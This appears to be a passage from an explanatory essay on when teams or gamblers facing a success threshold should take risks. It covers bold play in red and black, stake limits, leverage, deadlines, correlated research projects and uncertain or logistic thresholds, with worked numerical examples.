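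How much such a fund can borrow depends on how closely its projects are linked. Lo (2021) proposes in slides that a fund invest in 150 drug programmes at once, which would reduce risk enough to make borrowing feasible. The slides give an 87.44% chance of at least five successes, which is the figure for 150 independent programmes with a 5% chance each. Suppose instead that all 150 relied on one premise with an even chance of being true, and that each programme had a 10% chance of success if the premise was true and no chance otherwise. Each would still have a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least five successes would fall to about 50%, which few bondholders would accept.

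Lo and Siah found no historical estimates of the correlation between projects, so they assumed 0.20. Correlation made their fund less attractive, but its returns remained promising when the correlation was moderate. Over a wide range of assumptions, the fund did better with bonds than with shareholders' money alone.

A team can also ask for donations. Suppose an appeal costs 5 points and might bring in 45, which would take the team from 60 to exactly 100. The appeal is a better than fair gamble if it works more than one time in nine, and the team should then make it before staking the rest. If the team has to choose between the appeal and the 0.6 gamble, perhaps because donors won't wait, it should appeal only if donors are more than 60% likely to give.

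Outside funding can also disappear for many projects at once, causing them to fail together. Conter and Ion found that lack of money accounted for 2.2% of terminated drug trials in 2000 and 7.8% in 2023. These terminations were more common when stock markets were volatile or few companies were going public.

### When unspent money has another use

The argument for gambling depends on 60 points being worth no more than 0 if the team falls short, which is false if the team could use the points for something else. Suppose success is worth 1 and the 60 points would be worth 0.06 in their other use. A gamble that uses up all 60 must then succeed more than 6% of the time to be worth taking. A gamble with a 1% chance of success, which would be worth taking if the points had no other use, no longer is.

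Below the threshold, the payoff then rises with each point instead of staying flat. If every point has the same value v elsewhere, keeping the 60 points is worth 60v and the best fair gamble is worth 0.6. The team should gamble only if v is below 0.01, that is, if 100 points are worth less elsewhere than success.

The first few points often have the most valuable alternative use, such as paying wages already owed. Suppose the first 20 points are worth 0.3 in that use and the rest are worth nothing. Staking everything is worth 0.6, and keeping everything is worth 0.3. The best plan is a gamble that ends at either 100 or 20 with equal chances, which is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The team gives up some chance of success to avoid ending below 20.

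When the money has another use, that also limits how many approaches are worth funding, and links between the approaches lower the limit. Suppose the money for one approach would be worth as much elsewhere as a 0.06 increase in the chance of success. With five independent approaches at 0.2 each, the fifth still adds 0.08, so all five are worth funding. If they all depend on the premise that the problem is tractable, the second adds 0.1 but the third adds only 0.05, so only two are worth funding.

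In one of Scherer's calculations, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which gives only a 66% chance of success. One more trial would raise that chance by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth less than the $1,000 it would cost.

Trying approaches one at a time is also attractive when a project can save the money it doesn't need. In Nelson's aircraft example, Scherer considers building a second prototype only if the first is poor, and a third only if the second is poor too. The average cost is $80.4 million, compared with $88 million for building two prototypes at once, but the average wait rises from 50.8 months to 65.7.

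## What changes when there are several rounds or several outcomes

Trying research approaches one at a time saves money because each decision can use the results so far. A gambler who plays several rounds towards one goal can also use earlier results, and can choose how much to stake each time. The team that needs 100 points can get there in steps, and the odds determine whether it should take large or small ones.

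### Red and black

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved this problem for a simple game in a 1965 book. In red and black, named after the colour bets at roulette, a gambler stakes any part of her fortune on each round. Rounds are independent, and in each she wins an amount equal to her stake with probability p or loses the stake with probability q = 1 − p. She plays until she reaches a fixed goal or has nothing left. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains the book's results by comparing two strategies. Timid play stakes one unit every round. Bold play stakes everything, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

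Let f(x) be the timid gambler's chance of reaching a goal of a units from x units. One round takes her to x + 1 or x − 1, so

f(x) = p f(x + 1) + q f(x − 1), with f(0) = 0 and f(a) = 1.

Rearranging gives f(x + 1) − f(x) = (q/p) × (f(x) − f(x − 1)). Each extra unit therefore adds q/p times as much to her chance as the unit before it. Adding up these steps gives

f(x) = ((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1),

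or simply x/a if p is one half.

Under bold play, only the ratio of the fortune to the goal matters, so take the goal as 1. Up to half the goal, the gambler stakes everything and must win to stay in the game. From half the goal upwards, a win finishes the game and a loss leaves her with 2x − 1. Her chance F therefore satisfies

F(x) = p F(2x) if x is at most 1/2, and F(x) = p + q F(2x − 1) if x is at least 1/2.

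For example, a bold team with 60 points stakes 40 to reach 100. If it loses, it has 20 points and needs two wins to reach 80. At 80 it stakes 20, and a loss takes it back to 60. So F(0.6) = p + qp²(p + q F(0.6)). On an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red, p is 18/38 and F(0.6) is 0.56. With one-point stakes, the chance of reaching 100 is only 0.015.

The next table gives the chance of turning 10 units into 20.

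| Stake per round | p = 18/38 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 26% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 units | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 units | 45% | 50% | 54% |
| 10 units (bold play) | 47% | 50% | 52% |

The goal, starting sum and step payoff are the same in every column. Whether large stakes help depends on the sign of the edge, the average gain per unit staked, 2p − 1. A threshold alone therefore does not justify bold bets when there are many rounds.

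The difference between small stakes and bold play grows with the number of rounds. If a gambler has 100 units and needs 200, betting one unit at a time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts at roulette odds, but 99.97% of the time when the chance of winning each bet is 0.52. Bold play, which here means staking all 100 units at once, still succeeds 47% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second.

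At fair odds, extra rounds do not change the maximum chance of reaching the goal. Kuszmaul (2026) explains in *With Leverage, the Gambler is Not the One Who Gets Ruined* that every strategy that ends at exactly 0 or the goal then has the same chance of success. From 60 points, the chance of reaching 100 is 0.6, which is also the maximum for a single fair gamble.

### Why bold play is best at unfavourable odds

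Each round changes the gambler's average fortune by 2p − 1 times the stake. If she always ends at 0 or the goal a, adding up the rounds gives

a × chance of success = x − (q − p) × average total staked.

At unfavourable odds, the best strategy is therefore the one with the smallest average total stake. To turn 10 units into 20 at roulette odds, the bold gambler stakes 10 units once. On average, the timid gambler stakes about 92 units, one per round, and loses 4.8 of them to the house. At favourable odds, q − p is negative, and staking more in total raises the gambler's chance of reaching the target.

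This equation doesn't prove that bold play stakes the least. Siegrist's proof starts with a test that applies to any strategy. Let V(x) be the strategy's chance of success from x. The strategy is optimal if making any one different bet and then returning to it never helps:

p V(x + y) + q V(x − y) ≤ V(x) for every fortune x and every possible stake y.

If this holds and the gambler follows some other strategy, none of her bets raises the value of V at her fortune on average. When play ends, V is 1 if she has reached the goal and 0 if she is ruined, so its average is her chance of success. That chance therefore can't exceed V(x), the value she started with.

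The remaining step is to show that bold play passes the test. For any two fortunes, F at the midpoint must be at least p times F at the higher fortune plus q times F at the lower one. (Siegrist's printed inequality swaps p and q and points in the other direction.) The proof starts with fortunes that are fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. The formulas for F reduce each comparison to another whose fractions have denominators half as large. If the two fortunes lie on opposite sides of 1/2, this also adds a multiple of q − p, which is not negative at unfavourable odds. Repeating the reduction eventually leaves only the fortunes 0 and 1, for which the two sides are equal. Because F is continuous, the result extends to all other fortunes.

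Bold play is not the only optimal strategy. A gambler who has 3/8 of her goal can stake all her money, or she can stake 1/8 of the goal and try to reach half of it before betting everything. Both plans succeed with probability p² + p²q, so a small first stake at bad odds is not necessarily a mistake.

If the odds are favourable and stakes must be whole units, timid play is optimal. If there is no minimum stake, the gambler can bring her chance of reaching the goal as close to 1 as she likes by making her stakes smaller. *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability* (Berry, Heath and Sudderth, 1973) gives a strategy that reaches the goal with probability 1. The gambler stakes the square of her fortune, measured as a fraction of the goal. For example, with a tenth of the goal, she stakes a hundredth. Her stakes shrink faster than her fortune as she loses, so she is never ruined and eventually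 recovers. This result contradicts Random's *Optimal Strategies*, a page of an online probability course, which concludes that no strategy is optimal when the odds are favourable and there is no minimum stake.

A gambler may also choose between bets with different edges. *Continuous-Time Red and Black* considers a player who continually chooses both the drift (the average gain per unit of time) and the variance of her position. She maximises her chance of reaching the goal by choosing the highest ratio of drift to variance. For example, suppose a team has 60 points and must reach 100 before 0. One method loses 1 point a day on average with a daily variance of 100, and another loses 2 points with a variance of 400. The second method succeeds 48% of the time and the first 36%, despite the second's faster losses. If both methods gained points at those rates instead, the first would succeed 81%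 of the time and the second 71%.

### Stake limits, longer odds and borrowing

Bold play needs large stakes, but many gamblers face a limit on each bet. If the limit is the goal divided by a whole number, the best strategy is still to stake as much as possible without betting more than is needed to reach the goal. If the team has 60 points and bets at roulette odds, a limit of 20 points lowers its best chance of reaching 100 from 0.56 to 0.54, and a limit of 5 lowers it to 0.35.

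With other limits, staking the maximum can be a mistake. An argument in Schweinsberg (2005), *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, applies to a gambler with 49 points, a goal of 100 and a limit of 30. If she stakes 30 and loses, three wins take her from 19 to 38, 68 and 98, and she needs a fourth. If she stakes 29 and loses, three wins take her from 20 to 40, 70 and 100. When the chance of winning each round is low enough, the benefit of keeping that one point outweighs any disadvantage of staking less.

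David Heath, William Pruitt and William Sudderth showed in 1972 that bold play can fail in this way when the chance of winning a round is small. Schweinsberg proves that, at all unfavourable odds, it fails from some starting fortune whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the goal. Chen, Chung and colleagues (2008), in *On Nonoptimality of Bold Play for Subfair Red-and-Black*, prove the same for several families of rational limits. They conjecture that the same holds for every limit below half the goal that does not divide the goal evenly.

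Being able to choose the odds helps a gambler only slightly. *How to Gamble If You Must* (Chen, Grigorescu and Shepp, 2009) discusses a casino where gamblers can bet at any odds but always lose the same share of their stake on average. If that share is 5.3%, as on the roulette wheel, no strategy gives the team more than a 0.58 probability of getting from 60 points to 100. A single bet of all 60 points gives 0.57, and bold play at even money gives 0.56. The team can approach 0.58 by making a series of small bets at long odds, each large enough to bring it to 100 if it wins. It often wins before it has staked most of its points, so it loses less to the house on average.

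Many small bets become better than one large bet when a gambler can borrow. Kuszmaul considers a gambler who makes fair bets and can risk up to L times her current fortune on each, with a lender covering any loss beyond what she has. Her chance of multiplying her fortune by m in a single bet is L/(m + L − 1). With many small bets, her chance approaches m^(−1/L), and Kuszmaul proves that no strategy can beat this. If L is 10 and she wants a thousand times her money, her chance is about 1% with one bet and about 50% with many small ones. Small bets are better because each win lets her borrow more for the next one.

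In this model, a long run of profits is weak evidence of skill. Kuszmaul notes that the investment bank Lehman Brothers multiplied its shareholders' equity by about eight between 1995 and 2008 while its assets were more than 20 times its equity. A gambler making fair bets with that much leverage would achieve the same growth about 90% of the time. The calculation leaves out interest and the new capital Lehman raised from shareholders, and Kuszmaul presents it only as a toy model. Lehman's creditors bore the losses when it failed in 2008.

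### Deadlines and moving targets

When the odds favour the gambler, smaller stakes make success more likely but take more rounds. *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2014) considers a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins each round with probability 0.6. If she stakes all $100 at once (bold play), she finishes in one round and succeeds 60% of the time. If she stakes one dollar at a time, she is almost certain to succeed but needs 500 rounds on average. If she stakes about a tenth of her money each time, she succeeds 99.99% of the time in an average of 45 rounds.

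With a fixed deadline, she can find the best stake by working backwards. Let f(i, T) be her best chance with i dollars and T rounds left. It is the largest value, over all allowed stakes s, of

p f(i + s, T − 1) + q f(i − s, T − 1).

Suppose a team has 50 points, needs 100, must stake multiples of 25 and wins each round with probability 0.6. With one round left, it must stake all 50. With two rounds left, it should also stake all 50, because 25-point stakes would require two wins in a row, which happens only 36% of the time. With three rounds left, staking 25 first is better, with a 64.8% chance of success instead of 60%. A short deadline can therefore justify a bold bet even when the odds favour the team.

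*Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that when the odds are unfavourable, bold play remains optimal even with a time limit in the continuous version of red and black.

A gambler might instead want to reach the goal as soon as possible on average. Leo Breiman conjectured in 1961 that she should stake a fixed fraction of her money until she is close enough, and then stake enough to reach the goal with one win. Hayes (2011), in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*, found a counterexample. Each bet pays two to one and wins with probability 2/3, and the gambler starts with 7/18 of the goal. Breiman's rule takes 14/3 rounds on average, while a smaller first stake lowers the average to 13/3 or less.

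The goal may also rise as the gambler plays. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, imagine a debtor whose debt grows by a fixed percentage with every bet. When a win pays even money, bold play remains optimal if the bet is unfavourable or fair. At longer odds it can fail if the debt grows fast enough, even though a growing debt might seem to be a further reason to hurry. When a win pays two to one, for example, bold play is not optimal if the debt grows by at least 50% per bet, though real debts seldom grow that fast between decisions.

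### When the odds are unknown

The right strategy depends on the sign of the edge, which a gambler may not know. Berry and colleagues found a strategy that is nearly optimal at all odds. The gambler sets aside a small reserve and plays boldly with the rest. If she loses everything but the reserve, she switches to staking the square of her fortune. Keeping the reserve only slightly lowers her chance of reaching the target when the odds are unfavourable, and she can always rebuild from it when they are favourable.

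Suppose she has half the goal, and p is equally likely to be 18/38 or 0.52. This strategy can bring her chance of reaching the goal close to 0.74, the average of 0.47 and 1. Staking everything at once gives her a 0.50 chance.

Rebuilding a fortune from a tiny reserve takes many rounds and very small stakes. Berry and colleagues show that when stakes must be whole units, there may be no single strategy that is nearly optimal at all odds. In one example, a gambler has 5 units and needs 8. If she knows p, her probability of winning each bet, then staking 1 unit is an optimal first bet whatever p is. But if p is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, their computer calculations show that she should stake 3.

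### Yearly pass marks and ten-year totals

So far, many rounds have led to one decisive outcome. Suppose instead that the team receives 60 new points every year for ten years and can't save them. If each year has its own pass mark of 100, the safe plan of keeping the 60 points fails every year. A fair gamble on 100 or 0 passes with probability 0.6, so gambling every year produces an average of six passes in ten years. A failure in one year doesn't affect the next, so the argument for gambling applies separately to each year.

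If the team can save points, it no longer has to gamble. By carrying over unused points, it can pass in years 2, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, which is also six passes but with no risk. Fair gambles can't average more than six, because the team receives 600 points in total and each pass needs 100. Saving does delay the first pass until year 2, which matters if the project is urgent.

Now suppose that only the ten-year total counts. The table compares two plans. The first makes a separate gamble on 100 or 0 in each of the ten years. The second saves all 600 points and, if they fall short of the required total, stakes them on reaching it.

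| Total required | Ten safe years | Ten yearly gambles on 100 | Saving, then one gamble if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 600 | 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.60 |

Reaching 1,000 through yearly gambles requires all ten to succeed, which happens with probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. One gamble with the whole 600 succeeds 60% of the time. If the required total is 600 or less, the safe plan always succeeds, and yearly gambling can only lower the chance of success.

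The yearly gambles do badly because each aims at 100, a number that no longer matters. The team can gamble every year and still have a 60% chance if it aims at the remaining gap. In the first year, it stakes its 60 points on reaching 460, because nine more safe years would then bring the total to 1,000. If it loses, it aims for 520 in the second year, 580 in the third, and so on up to 1,000 in the tenth. After the first win, it plays safe. Each gamble is a long shot, with a chance that falls from 13% in the first year to 6% in the last, but the chance that all ten fail is

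(400/460) × (460/520) × … × (940/1,000) = 0.4.

Whether the threshold argument applies therefore depends on the period over which results count. A manager's annual target can make yearly gambles look sensible even when the organisation cares about the total over ten years.

### When failure ends the project

A learner driver who fails a test can take it again, so one failure does little harm. In other cases, a failed gamble rules out every later attempt. Suppose that each year a team can choose either a gamble with a 0.6 chance of a pass or a safe plan with a 0.2 chance. A failed gamble closes the project for good, but the safe plan never does. The table shows the average number of passes from each choice this year, assuming the team chooses well afterwards.

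| Years left, including this one | Passes to expect after this year, if the project survives | Gamble now | Play safe now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.03 | 2.58 |

With ten years left, the team should play safe for seven years and gamble in the last three. This gives 2.58 passes on average, compared with 2.00 if it always plays safe and 1.49 if it gambles every year. The gamble would be the better choice in any year considered alone, because it has a 0.6 chance of a pass, compared with 0.2 for playing safe.

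Write g for the gamble's chance of a pass, s for the safe plan's chance and V for the number of passes to expect later if the project survives. Gambling is better when g(1 + V) is greater than s + V, which means that

V < (g − s) / (1 − g).

In the example, the team should gamble only if the rest of the project is worth less than one pass. If the safe plan has no chance of passing this year, the limit rises to 1.5 passes. Above that limit, the team should still choose the safe plan, even though it is certain to fail this year.

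But survival is valuable only if it leads to better chances later. If the safe plan never has a chance of passing and no better gamble appears, the project's future is worth less than 1.5 passes no matter how long it lasts, so the team should gamble every year. Frederick Smith was in a similar position in Las Vegas. By his account, keeping FedEx's last $5,000 would have preserved very little.

When the goal is survival, a much higher average gain may not justify the risk. *On Periodic and Aperiodic Optimal Strategies in Solvency Games* (Guilmant, Luca and colleagues, 2026) describes an investor who has 1 unit and wants to avoid ever reaching 0. One action gains 10 units or loses 1 with equal probability, for an average gain of 4.5. The other gains 1 unit with probability 3/4 and otherwise loses 1, for an average gain of 0.5. The first action ruins the investor immediately half the time, while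 always choosing the second leads to eventual ruin only a third of the time.

### Waiting for information

Later rounds can also be valuable because the team will know more by then. Suppose it can back one of two designs. One succeeds with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.3, but nobody knows which is which. If the team picks one now, its chance of success is 0.6. If a test next month will identify the better design, waiting raises that chance to 0.9, provided the opportunity is still open. The team should wait if the opportunity is more than two-thirds likely to remain open.

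The test helps only because it can change the team's choice. Suppose there is one design, and the test will show whether its chance of success is 0.9 or 0.3. If the safe plan is certain to fail and the budget has no other use, the team will back the design whatever the result, so it has no reason to wait for the test.

In red and black, knowing p, the probability of winning a round, helps a gambler choose her stakes. Berry and colleagues point out that if she can watch rounds without betting, she can wait until she is nearly sure whether the odds favour her. Suppose she has 10 units, needs 20 and must stake whole units, and p is equally likely to be 18/38 or 0.52. If she learns p first, she can stake everything when p is 18/38 and one unit at a time when it is 0.52, which gives her a 0.58 chance of reaching 20. Her chance is 0.50 if she stakes everything immediately.

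However, she would have to watch about 1,260 rounds to tell the two values apart with a 5% chance of error whichever one is true. She should wait only if the table is at least 85% likely to stay open that long.

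## What changes when the threshold's position is unknown

A gambler at a casino knows how much money she needs, even if she doesn't know the odds, but other people are less sure of their goal. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) points out that government contractors often have exact specifications to meet, while commercial firms must guess what their customers require. Researchers rarely know how much work a problem needs until they have solved it.

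Suppose the team with 60 points needs either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Keeping the 60 succeeds half the time. The fair gamble on 100 or 0 succeeds with probability 0.6, since 100 is enough in both cases, so the team should still take it. If the team could learn the requirement first, it would gamble only if it needed 100, and its chance of success would rise to 0.8.

If the requirement is instead 55 with probability 0.7, keeping the 60 beats the gamble on 100 or 0. A smaller gamble that leaves the team at 55 with probability 8/9 and at 100 with probability 1/9 is better still. It succeeds with probability 0.73.

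### The effective payoff

Write T for the unknown threshold and G(x) for the probability that T is at most x. Suppose the result X turns out to be x. If T is independent of X, this tells the team nothing about T, so the chance that x is enough is G(x). Averaging over all the results that can occur gives

P(X ≥ T) = E[G(X)].

So the team should choose as if G were its payoff function. If the threshold is known, G is the step payoff. Otherwise, G rises from 0 to 1 more gradually, and Jensen's inequality and the concave envelope apply to G as they do to any other payoff.

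The slope of G at any point is the density of the threshold T there, so G is convex where the density is rising and concave where it is falling. An even gamble that moves the team d points up or down from x raises the team's chance of success if the threshold is more likely to lie in the d points above x than in the d points below.

*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) uses this identity in reverse. Any continuous, increasing and bounded utility function can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it then has all the properties of a G. A person who maximises expected utility therefore makes the same choices as someone who maximises the chance of beating an independent random benchmark.

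### Uniform and bell-shaped thresholds

Suppose T is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 200. G is then a straight line over that range, so as long as no result exceeds 200, the chance of success is the average result divided by 200 and the team is risk-neutral. Keeping 60 points and taking the gamble on 100 or 0 both succeed with probability 0.3. The gamble that ends at 420 or 20 succeeds with probability only 0.19, because points beyond 200 don't raise the chance of success.

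Experimenters who pay subjects in lottery tickets create a threshold whose position is unknown. Berg, Rietz and Dickhaut (2008), in *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, describe a version in which a subject wins if her points reach a number drawn from 1 to 1,000. Experimenters can also make the chance of winning rise with points along a curve. When the curve was convex, subjects nearly always chose the riskier of two bets with the same average, and when it was concave, they mostly chose the safer one. But subjects who had already bid for money in auctions kept bidding much as before, out of habit, when the experimenters switched to tickets.

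If T has a bell-shaped distribution, its density rises to a peak and then falls, so G is S-shaped. Suppose T is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Below the peak, gambling can help. A sure 60 succeeds 2.3% of the time, while an even gamble on 40 or 80 succeeds 8.0% of the time. Above the peak, gambling can hurt. A sure 140 succeeds 97.7% of the time, while an even gamble on 120 or 160 succeeds 92.0% of the time.

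The rule of seeking risk below the peak and avoiding it above applies only to gambles whose outcomes all fall on the same side of the peak. From 110 points, a fair gamble between 0 and 129 succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 69% for staying put. From 60 points, the best fair gamble has the same two outcomes and succeeds 43% of the time. Aiming for 100, the average threshold, succeeds only 30% of the time, because the threshold is higher than that half the time. A team unsure of its threshold should often aim well past its best estimate.

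Uncertainty about the threshold also makes extra spread less valuable. If X and T are both normal and independent, the z rule for a known threshold still works after you add the variance of T to the variance of X. The table shows a team that averages 60 when the threshold averages 100.

| Standard deviation of the threshold | Chance if the result's standard deviation is 20 | Chance if it is 40 |
|---|---|---|
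| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 40 | 18.6% | 24.0% |

Doubling the spread of results adds almost 14 percentage points when the team knows the threshold, but only about 5 in the last row. Bordley and LiCalzi expect people to be less sure of future requirements than of present ones. In their example, where the peak drifts at random, someone planning further ahead should be less risk-seeking below the peak and less risk-averse above it.

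No single known threshold can replace an uncertain one for every plan. *Utility-Probability Duality* describes how to find the known threshold that would give a particular plan the same chance of success. In the middle row, that threshold is about 88 for the narrower plan and 96 for the wider one.

### S-shaped utility

Psychologists have found that people are often risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, so their utility is S-shaped around their present wealth. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest this is because a person asked to think about changes in wealth may treat present wealth as the most likely benchmark. The benchmark's density then peaks there, so G is convex over losses and concave over gains. A person who thinks about final wealth may instead compare herself with the general population, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the resulting curve would be concave over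 most of its range.

They also explain ordinary risk aversion as the attitude of someone whose benchmark is most likely to be low. They call such a benchmark pessimistic, which is confusing here because a low threshold is easy to reach, so expecting one is optimistic.

People usually also mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. Castagnoli and Li Calzi attribute this to a benchmark with a longer tail above present wealth than below it. Bordley and LiCalzi give the lognormal distribution as an example, but it produces the opposite effect. If present wealth and the distribution's peak are both 100, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, losing 50 lowers the chance of success by 28 percentage points and gaining 50 raises it by 31. The person should therefore accept an even bet of 50. Changing the spread doesn't reverse this, because a lognormal density is always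 lower at a given distance below its peak than at the same distance above.

Choices alone can't show whether the benchmark account is true. Bordley and LiCalzi prove that someone who maximises expected utility and someone who maximises the chance of meeting an uncertain target can behave identically. Testing the account would require separate evidence of what people think the benchmark is. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it might be the value of walking away from the choice, a minimum wealth the person can't determine exactly, or the prize the person regards as fair, but admit that none of these fully convinces them.

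### A small chance without a reason to gamble

Suppose the density of T falls everywhere. An exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 is an example, with

G(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,000).

A sure 60 points now succeeds 5.8% of the time, and an even gamble on 0 or 120 succeeds 5.7% of the time. Longer shots do worse, with a 6% chance of 1,000 points succeeding only 3.8% of the time. Because G is concave everywhere, no fair gamble beats keeping the 60 points, even though the team will almost certainly fail.

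**A low chance of success does not by itself justify gambling.** Another team might also have a 5.8% chance with 60 points because its threshold is normally distributed around 91 with a standard deviation of 20. The even gamble on 0 or 120 would raise its chance to 46%. If 60 is too low, this team thinks the threshold is probably a little higher, whereas the first team thinks it could be almost anywhere above.

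The first team is mildly risk-averse. Taking the gamble is about as bad for it as losing 1.8 points, so a risky plan that averaged 62 instead of 60 would be slightly better than the safe one.

Falling densities naturally describe research problems that nobody knows how to solve. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a problem is solved once researchers have put in some unknown amount of resources, D. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of D, the post suggests treating every doubling of resources within some range as equally likely to bring success. Over a range from 10 to 10,000 units, each doubling adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Spending 60 units then succeeds 26% of the time, while an even gamble between spending 20 and 100 units succeeds 22% of the time.

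The post proposes a test for this degree of ignorance, which is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing D. If D follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that only just passes the test, its probability density on the ordinary scale peaks where the chance of success is 0.14%. Past that point, small even gambles lower the chance. Once the chance reaches about 0.4%, no fair gamble of any size raises it, provided results can't fall below 0. People this unsure of a problem's difficulty therefore have almost no reason to seek risk, even when they are very unlikely to succeed.

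Knowing more about the problem can restore the reason to gamble. In one of the post's examples, the problem includes 1,000 units of routine work, so anything less is sure to fail. In another, a slow method is known to work at 100,000 units, so a team slightly short of that might do well to gamble.

Doubt about whether the problem has a solution, by contrast, doesn't change how the plans rank. If the problem is solvable with probability 0.1, every plan's chance of success is a tenth of what it would be if a solution were certain to exist. Such doubt can make success very unlikely, but it gives the team no reason to prefer a riskier plan as long as the team has no better use for its points.

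A team can also become risk-seeking when it must meet several unknown requirements at once. Suppose there are three independent requirements, each drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,000. A sure result of 60 meets all three 0.02% of the time, while an even gamble on 0 or 120 does so 0.07% of the time, because the chances multiply and a larger result raises each of them. If meeting any one of the three is enough, the sure 60 is better, succeeding 16.5% of the time compared with 15.1% for the gamble. Bordley and LiCalzi prove the general version of this second case, showing that if the chance of meeting each requirement is concave in the result, the chance of meeting at least one is concave too.

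### The logistic success curve

A common way to model an uncertain threshold is the logistic curve,

G(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s)),

where m is the midpoint, at which success has an even chance, and s is a scale that sets how gradual the rise is. Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives odds of e^((x − m)/s), so

log-odds = (x − m)/s.

Each extra point adds 1/s to the log-odds, wherever the midpoint lies. If the scale s is 20, gaining 20 points multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The same formula holds if the threshold is known and the result has logistic noise around its average.

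The same gain in log-odds can produce very different gains in probability. The dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* concerns a start-up whose founder doesn't take security seriously. An investor hopes good advice might raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. The security expert replies that it might multiply the odds by five, from one in a million to one in 200,000, which still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold increase in odds would take a project from 15% to 47%.

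The gain in probability from one more point is p(1 − p)/s, where p is the present chance. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) asks what happens when p itself is uncertain. If the log-odds gain doesn't depend on p, the average gain in probability is proportional to

average p × (1 − average p) − variance of p.

Uncertainty about p therefore always reduces the expected benefit of a small improvement. Suppose the scale is 20, the team has 100 points, and the midpoint is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The team's overall chance of success is 0.5, but success is either nearly certain or nearly impossible, depending on the midpoint. Another 20 points raise the overall chance to only 0.51. If the midpoint were known to be 100, the same 20 points would raise it to 0.73. The log-odds rule therefore holds for each possible midpoint, but not for the chance averaged over them.

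Forethought applies the formula to the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a mostly great future. Uncertainty about that chance cuts the estimated benefit of extra effort by about 60%. The figure depends on one author's guess at the distribution, and Forethought is cautious about drawing big conclusions from it.

Far below the midpoint, G(x) is close to e^((x − m)/s), which is convex, so spread helps. For a normal result with average μ and variance σ²,

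E[e^((X − m)/s)] = e^((μ + σ²/(2s) − m)/s).

The spread therefore raises the chance of success as much as adding σ²/(2s) points to the average would. With a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of 20, this is 400/40 = 10 points. If the midpoint is 200, a plan that averages 60 with this spread and a plan that always scores 70 both succeed about 0.15% of the time. The formula is accurate only when μ + σ²/s is well below the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 60, that sum is 240, and the formula gives a chance of 8.2% when the true chance is 2.3%.

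The value of spread doesn't depend on the midpoint. If a team raises its estimate of the midpoint from 200 to 400, it becomes far less hopeful of reaching the threshold, but it should give up no more of its average for extra spread than before. Under other kinds of beliefs about the threshold, it might give up more or less. The table shows how many points of average a team should give up for one more point of standard deviation, starting from an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 20.

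| Belief about the threshold | Average 200 | Average 400 | Average 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 7 | 17 | 37 |
| Normal, standard deviation 40 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Logistic, scale 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.025 |

The normal and logistic thresholds have almost the same standard deviation, 40 and 36, but the logistic has thicker tails. A more distant threshold makes risk more attractive only in the first two rows. These rates depend on how quickly the density falls far below the centre, where people have the least evidence for their beliefs.

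### Thresholds that move with the result

The identity fails if T and X are correlated, because the result then carries information about the threshold. Suppose a saver will need 200 if inflation is high and 100 if it is low, with equal chances. One investment pays 200 when inflation is high and 100 when it is low, so it always succeeds. Another pays 100 when inflation is high and 200 when it is low, so it succeeds half the time. Both have the same distribution of results, so E[G(X)] is 0.75 for each, although the true probabilities of success are 1 and 0.5.

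If T and X are dependent, G(x) must be replaced by the probability that T is at most x given that X equals x. That probability can differ between plans, so there may be no single payoff curve to test for convexity. *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) shows that ranking plans by their chance of beating a benchmark is equivalent to ordinary expected utility when the benchmark is independent of the plans' results. When it isn't, the value of a given result can depend on the circumstances in which it occurs.

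Sometimes a change of units restores independence. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend measuring savings and needs in real terms if inflation is the only link between them. They also consider people who raise their target when they see a promising offer. If the new target is a weighted average of the old target and the offer, the adjustment doesn't change whether the offer meets the target.

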